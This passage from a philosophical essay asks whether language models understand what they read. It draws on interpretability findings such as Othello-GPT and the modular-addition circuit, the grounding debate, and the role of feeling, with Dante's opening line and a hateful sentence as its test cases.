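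The obvious objection is that a system can answer well without understanding anything. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that imitates intelligence by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, mentions critics who compare language models to students who have picked up their professors' jargon but don't know what they are talking about. Further questions will often expose such students but would never expose Block's machine. Beckmann and Queloz therefore look at how models produce their answers and distinguish three kinds of understanding by the mechanism behind each.

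On one account, a model has conceptual understanding when it connects many descriptions of a thing with a single internal state. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and its strongest responses were only to that bridge. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. They found millions of other features, including some for slurs. This kind of understanding can be modest, since a feature for slurs might respond equally to a person who uses an insult and a person who quotes it.

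State-of-the-world understanding requires a model to keep track of facts, including facts that change. The best evidence that a model can do this comes from Othello-GPT, a small model trained on written records of the board game Othello. When a player traps a row of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the whole row changes to that player's colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. The model never saw a board or the rules. Researchers also left out of the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and the model still predicted legal moves in those games.

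Researchers could use probes to read the state of all 64 squares from the model's activations, most simply when they sorted the discs into "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. When they changed the recorded state of a square, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. Block's table contains no record of a board that anyone could alter this way. Near the end of a game, though, the model seemed to rely less on its record of the board, perhaps because shortcuts were good enough.

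Principled understanding means having a rule that covers many cases. In one experiment, a small network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 55 + 71 makes 13. It first memorised its examples and failed on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get the new sums right as well. The researchers found that it was treating numbers as angles on a circle of 113 steps and adding the angles. In effect, it gave each possible answer *c* to the sum of *a* and *b* this score:

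score(c) = the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over five different whole numbers k

For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine is 1. With k = 1 alone, the wrong answer 14 would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer, 13. With k = 40 alone, 14 would score −0.61. Adding several such terms therefore makes the right answer stand out.

While the network was memorising, it stored every sum as a separate fact. Once it had learned the rule, it applied the same procedure to every pair of numbers, so it could do sums it had never seen. If understanding is a grasp of connections, then uniform processing can be a sign of it. A person who had to relearn Italian for every poem would understand the language less well than someone who reads every poem in the same way.

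These examples don't show that the networks understand Othello or addition. A pocket calculator also applies a general rule to every sum, but few people would say it understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz consider a similar objection, that jet streams emerge in a climate model though nobody thinks the model understands them. They answer that Othello-GPT represents the board in a simpler and more orderly form, and uses that representation to choose moves. That is a real difference, but it isn't clear why a more orderly record should amount to understanding.

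A better answer is that the calculator grasps too few connections. It can't explain a sum, spot an error in a restaurant bill or say why adding apples to Tuesdays makes no sense. Language models can often do these things, so on this account they are much closer to understanding than a calculator. Beckmann and Queloz also think that shortcuts and deeper mechanisms coexist in the same model. One therefore has to ask which of them produced a particular answer. The moderation systems that ignored the word "not" apparently relied on a shortcut.

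If understanding means grasping connections, step 3 is true. A system that drew the same conclusions from Dante's line as from the hateful sentence would have missed the connections in at least one of them. But the same arithmetic can lead to different conclusions, so step 3 doesn't count against a language model until someone shows that its conclusions don't follow the content.

### The octopus and the coconut

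Conceptual role seems less adequate for understanding the hateful sentence than for understanding Dante's hell. The minority exists, unlike the ditch in canto 28. A reader who knew only how the minority's name relates to other words might not realise that it refers to real people whom the writer could harm. Many philosophers and linguists therefore think that understanding also requires grounding, a connection between words and the things they are about.

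The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this in 2020 with a story that *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and exchange messages by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and begins to answer both castaways itself.

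Bender and Koller thought the octopus would eventually give itself away, for instance when asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. In their version, the castaways may never notice the change, but the octopus still has no connection with coconuts, so its messages seem to mean something only to the people who read them.

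Piantadosi and Hill admit that the octopus could not pick out a coconut. They reply that people who did not know that water was H₂O could not have identified it by its chemical composition, yet still meant something by the word. This comparison credits the octopus with too much, because those people drank water and washed in it, whereas the octopus has never had any contact with a coconut.

Suppose a castaway sends the first line of the *Inferno* and the octopus, which has overheard a good deal of Italian, sends back the second. Suppose it also answers the hateful sentence with a protest. On the grounding account, it understands neither the verse nor the hateful sentence, because it has never connected words to the things they refer to. The way its brain processes the signals is not the obstacle. If it swam to the beach and somebody held up a coconut while tapping out the word, it could begin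 to learn what the word refers to without any change in how its brain works.

### Søgaard's reply and the trace that Dante left

Søgaard thinks language models are closer to understanding than this account suggests. According to Havlík, Søgaard argues that people sometimes understand language unconsciously, so a machine doesn't need consciousness to understand it. Søgaard thinks models already have part of what understanding requires and mainly lack practice at the "pointing game", in which somebody points at a thing and names it.

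Landgrebe and Smith reply that Søgaard can't separate relations among words from the ties between words and things. People connect "path" with "road" because they talk about paths and roads. Landgrebe and Smith see only syntax in a machine, as in programs that prove theorems. Those programs handle logical formulas correctly, but nobody seems to have suggested that they understand the formulas. Landgrebe and Smith say that only a human reader can recover the meaning of a written text by interpreting it.

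This last claim creates a difficulty for them. Dante died in 1321, so today's readers have never heard him speak and have only his text. On Landgrebe and Smith's view, that text preserves no more than a trace of what he intended. If readers can recover his meaning from it, the trace must be enough for somebody with the right background. The disagreement with Søgaard is then about what that background must include. Landgrebe and Smith require a will and consciousness, and they claim that no machine can have either because nobody can model them mathematically.

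### How a vector could be about something

Coelho Mollo and Millière call the octopus's difficulty, as it arises in language models, the vector grounding problem. It derives from Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem of 1990. Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where each definition leads to more signs. A language model has vectors instead of signs, but it too seems unable to connect them to anything else.

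People use "grounding" to mean at least five different things. The table applies each meaning to the word "wood", as in the dark wood of Dante's second line.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects "wood" with |
|---|---|
| Referential | Actual woods |
| Sensorimotor | Stored sights, sounds and movements, such as walking among trees |
| Relational | Other words, such as "tree" and "dark" |
| Communicative | What another speaker means by it in a conversation |
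| Epistemic | Information in a database or other store of knowledge |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect representations with one another without settling what any of them is about. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is what matters but thinks nobody has solved the problem yet.

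Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a model with sensory data, such as input from a camera, might lack reference, and that a model trained only on text might have it. In their thought experiment, millions of people receive an implant at birth that records everything they perceive and every movement they make. A network then learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. It would connect the word "wood" with the sight of trees and the sound of footsteps on leaves, but it would learn entirely from recordings of other people's lives, just as a language model learns from what other people wrote. If the network's states are about woods, this must be because the recordings carry information about woods, and text carries some of that information too.

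They take two conditions for reference from philosophical theories of content, and these overlap with Harding's criteria for representation. First, an internal state must carry information about a thing because of some causal connection with it, and the system must use that information. Second, learning or selection must have given the state the function of carrying this information, which makes it possible for the state to be wrong.

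A language model has no direct causal connection with woods or minorities, but the people who wrote its training text had one. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still refer to it because they learned the word through a chain of speakers that leads back to people who handled it. Everyone who refers to Dante today does so through such a chain. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar argument by Mandelkern and Linzen. People can refer to the mathematician Peano or the Andromeda galaxy because they belong to a community with a history of using those names, and a model trained on that community's texts may inherit the reference.

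A weakness of this comparison is that people who learn about uranium from others already know many words for things they have encountered. Durt makes this point in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* with the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. A dictionary can explain that it resembles an oboe, but only to a reader who already understands some of the words in the definition. Even a baby that knows no words may understand some of what the people around it are doing. Durt distinguishes this wider context from "co-text", the surrounding text, which is all that a language model has. Testimony can clearly extend a person's reference to new things, but the example of uranium doesn't settle whether it can give reference to a system that starts with none.

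A different objection, from Krzanowski's *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* (2025), is that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would also write fluently, so training on meaningful text does not pass the meaning on. This would refute someone who inferred meaning from fluency alone, but Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on the text's origin. The nonsense would not come from people describing woods or uranium, so on their view the two models would differ in reference even if they were equally fluent.

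### Whether training rewards the truth

The second condition is harder to meet. In its basic training, a model succeeds if it predicts the next token in what people wrote, whether or not what they wrote is true. In a post by somebody who believes that the earth is flat, the right prediction after "the earth is" may well be "flat".

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a later stage of training can supply the missing standard. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same question by how truthful, helpful and harmless they are. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and further training adjusts the language model so that its answers would rank higher. Because the truth of an answer depends on the world, they argue, the language model acquires the function of producing true answers, and when it produces a false one, it fails at that function and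 misrepresents the world.

But people can reward only what they believe. If they all thought that Dante was born in Rome, the training would favour that answer. In reply to a related worry, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that representation does not require accuracy. An animal that often runs from harmless noises may still represent predators, because fleeing needlessly harms it much less than failing to flee. This reply helps, but in the animal's case real predators did the selecting, by eating the animals that stayed. In a model's training, the world affects the outcome only through the opinions of the people who rank the answers.

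A model's answers could have the function of being true even if none of its internal states referred to a particular thing. Showing that some state is about the minority in the hateful sentence therefore requires a further argument. Training for harmlessness may help, because people mark down answers that assist an attack on a group. A state that detected such attacks would then have the function of detecting them, and it would fail at that function if it responded to a question about getting rid of rats.

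In a later blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that models now more often handle images as well as text and work within systems that use tools. A model that runs a program and gets an error message depends less on people's opinions of its answer. In the paper itself, they argue only that a model's states can be about things in the world, and they say this would probably not be enough for understanding.

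Other sceptics appeal to intentions. According to *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, the same words can express different things on different occasions, so their meaning depends on the speaker's intentions, and language models have none of the right kind. This argument is about what a model writes, whereas the argument about Dante is about what it reads. A reader has to recognise what Dante intended, but she doesn't need to intend anything by his line herself.

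The grounding account also requires a careful reading of step 3. In Putnam's story about a distant planet, two people in identical brain states think about different liquids, yet both understand the word "water". If step 3 meant that content must make a difference even where form stays the same, it would imply that these two people understand nothing. Step 3 is plausible only if it means, more loosely, that the system's states must generally differ where the content differs. Language models may well meet that requirement, and it does not matter whether they do so with one set of operations or several. They might still lack reference, but that would be a separate objection.

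*Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing specialists who responded agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Computers that don't give a damn

On a third account, a text can only have meaning for a reader to whom things matter, or who can feel what it describes. Grasping connections and referring to things, by contrast, don't require anyone to care. Haugeland complained that computers don't give a damn, although he also argued that a well-designed machine can get the meaning right by getting the syntax right.

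The best case for this account comes from how people talk about cruelty. Suppose a boy shouts an insult he has heard at home. He can define it and knows which group it refers to, but he is puzzled when the girl he shouted it at bursts into tears. An adult might tell him he doesn't understand what he said. He needs to feel, or at least imagine, what it was like for her, and a better definition would not help him do that.

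Many people think something similar about beauty. They hold that a person can judge a work's beauty only from their own experience of it, a view Richard Wollheim called the "acquaintance principle". Someone who has never read Dante can learn from critics that the *Inferno* is beautiful, just as they can learn that it has 34 cantos, but it would be odd for them to announce how beautiful it is on that basis alone. If a language model has no experiences, its praise of Dante is always second-hand too.

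Creatori di futuro's *Spiegare il male a una macchina* ("Explaining harm to a machine") applies this account to hate speech. The Italian essay begins with clumsy attempts to detect hatred automatically. It argues that insults and humiliation are detestable because they hurt, and that people know what hurting means because they have bodies that suffer and respond to others' suffering. No description could replace this knowledge, because it would have to list every person's fears and weaknesses and would be out of date at once. To a machine without a similar body, words for feelings are only statistical correlations and algebraic operations.

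The objection is that a machine has no body like ours, so mentioning algebra adds nothing to it. People also do not need a complete list of what hurts. Someone who has never stammered can learn from a person who stammers that it is humiliating to have others finish your sentences.

### The moderator who feels nothing

A person may recognise that a text is cruel, be disposed to do something about it, and be moved by it. These responses are easy to confuse and often occur together, but a person can have some without the others.

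| Person who meets the hateful sentence | Recognises that it is cruel | Tends to act against it | Is moved by its cruelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moderator who feels nothing | Yes | Yes | No |
| A bystander who is afraid to object | Yes | No | Yes |
| The writer, who wants it to hurt | Yes | No | No, or only with pleasure |
| A child who knows only that the voice is angry | No | No | No, only frightened by the tone |

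A content moderator might never have felt pity or disgust at anything she has read and still identify cruel posts more reliably than her colleagues do, including polite posts that contain no insults. She could explain that calling people vermin is worse than calling them rude because people exterminate vermin, and her colleagues might ask her what new forms of abuse mean. It would be strange to say that only her colleagues understand hateful sentences.

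She does lack something, because she doesn't know what it is like to read such a sentence about oneself. But colleagues who have never been the target of such hatred don't fully know this either, and they understand the sentence well enough to delete it.

The writer is a harder case for the third account. He chose "vermin" because he knew how it would sound to the people he was attacking. He understands the sentence at least as well as most of its readers, yet it doesn't revolt him. A defender of the account might answer that he feels hatred and can imagine the pain he wants to cause. That answer doesn't extend to the moderator, who feels nothing.

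Somebody might doubt that the moderator could exist, because perhaps people learn to recognise cruelty only by feeling it, and a person without feelings would keep missing new forms of it. This claim about how people learn may be true. It would then be a reason to expect mistakes from a reader without feelings, and one could check for them. But it would not show that a reader who made no such mistakes had failed to understand.

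The philosopher Alison Hills distinguishes knowing that something is wrong from understanding why. Someone can know that the hateful sentence is wrong because a trusted friend told them. To understand why it is wrong, they must be able to explain the reasons and apply them to new cases without relying on the friend. Beckmann and Queloz cite Hills on the ability to draw inferences that comes with grasping something. Moral understanding of this kind is therefore largely a matter of seeing connections, and the moderator has it. She might still fall short as a person, since most people want others to be appalled by cruelty as well as able to explain it.

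The same is true of Dante. A bored pupil may translate his line perfectly and explain the image of the path but feel nothing, and so understand the line without appreciating it. A critic who is too tired to enjoy the opening can still show how it works, by pointing out that Dante begins with "our life" and then says that he found himself alone in the wood. Appreciation may well require experience, but step 3 concerns content, which the pupil has grasped.

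A language model could be in the moderator's position. In experiments, Anthropic researchers found that internal states connected with emotions affect what a model chooses, but they did not claim that the model feels anything.

### The scribe who copies hieroglyphs

If a model turned out to be conscious, that would not settle the matter either. Krzanowski imagines a person who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious, draws each sign deliberately and may produce a text that an Egyptologist can read, but the signs mean nothing to the copier. Krzanowski concludes that consciousness, even combined with purposeful action, is not enough to give a system meaning of its own.

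This seems right, but the copier shows only that consciousness is not sufficient for understanding. Consciousness might still be necessary, and Krzanowski doesn't deny that. The copier also differs from a language model in that nobody could ask the copier in hieroglyphs what the text implies and get a sensible reply.

Krzanowski thinks that to understand a text, a system must have beliefs that can be correct or incorrect for the system itself, and must be answerable to how things are. He says language models fail this test because their training only optimises probabilities, and meaning plays no part in it. This reason is weak because the goal of training doesn't determine what the resulting states do. Othello-GPT's training rewarded only the right next move, yet it produced a record of the board in the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that any theory of how meaning arises must start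 from processes without meaning, or it would assume what it is supposed to explain.

His positive requirement is more promising and suggests a better version of Haugeland's complaint. A reader might need to care whether they have understood a text correctly, though they might not need to be moved by it. If a pupil takes Dante's path for a real road and shrugs when the teacher objects, we may wonder whether the pupil was trying to say anything about the poem. The moderator passes this test because she checks her decisions and reverses them when she finds a mistake.

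It is unclear whether a language model does anything comparable. Many models revise an answer when a user points out an error, but a program can revise its output without minding about anything. The answer depends on what minding is. If it is a disposition to look for mistakes and correct them, researchers can test for it. If it requires having something to lose, as a living creature does, then even a model that corrected every mistake might not mind about them.

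### Why Dante and why hate speech

People with different accounts of understanding would choose different pairs of passages. Someone who thinks language models miss connections could choose "Lakelanders are vermin" and "Lakelanders are not vermin", where one word reverses the meaning. Someone who thinks models have no link with the world could choose the same hateful sentence about two minorities that share a name. Dante's line and the hateful sentence serve neither purpose well, because they differ in almost every word and even a program that counts words can tell them apart.

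The examples of Dante and hate speech do much more to suggest that a machine feels nothing than that it lacks understanding, because a machine that neither admires Dante nor recoils from hate speech seems to have missed what matters about both.

None of the four steps mentions admiration or revulsion, so the argument would need the further premise that nobody understands such passages without being moved by them. The moderator and the writer of the sentence are counterexamples. A language model may well never be moved by anything, but the fact that it uses the same arithmetic for every text is not evidence of that. If some computation can produce feelings, nobody has given a reason why it would have to use different operations for Dante and for hate speech.
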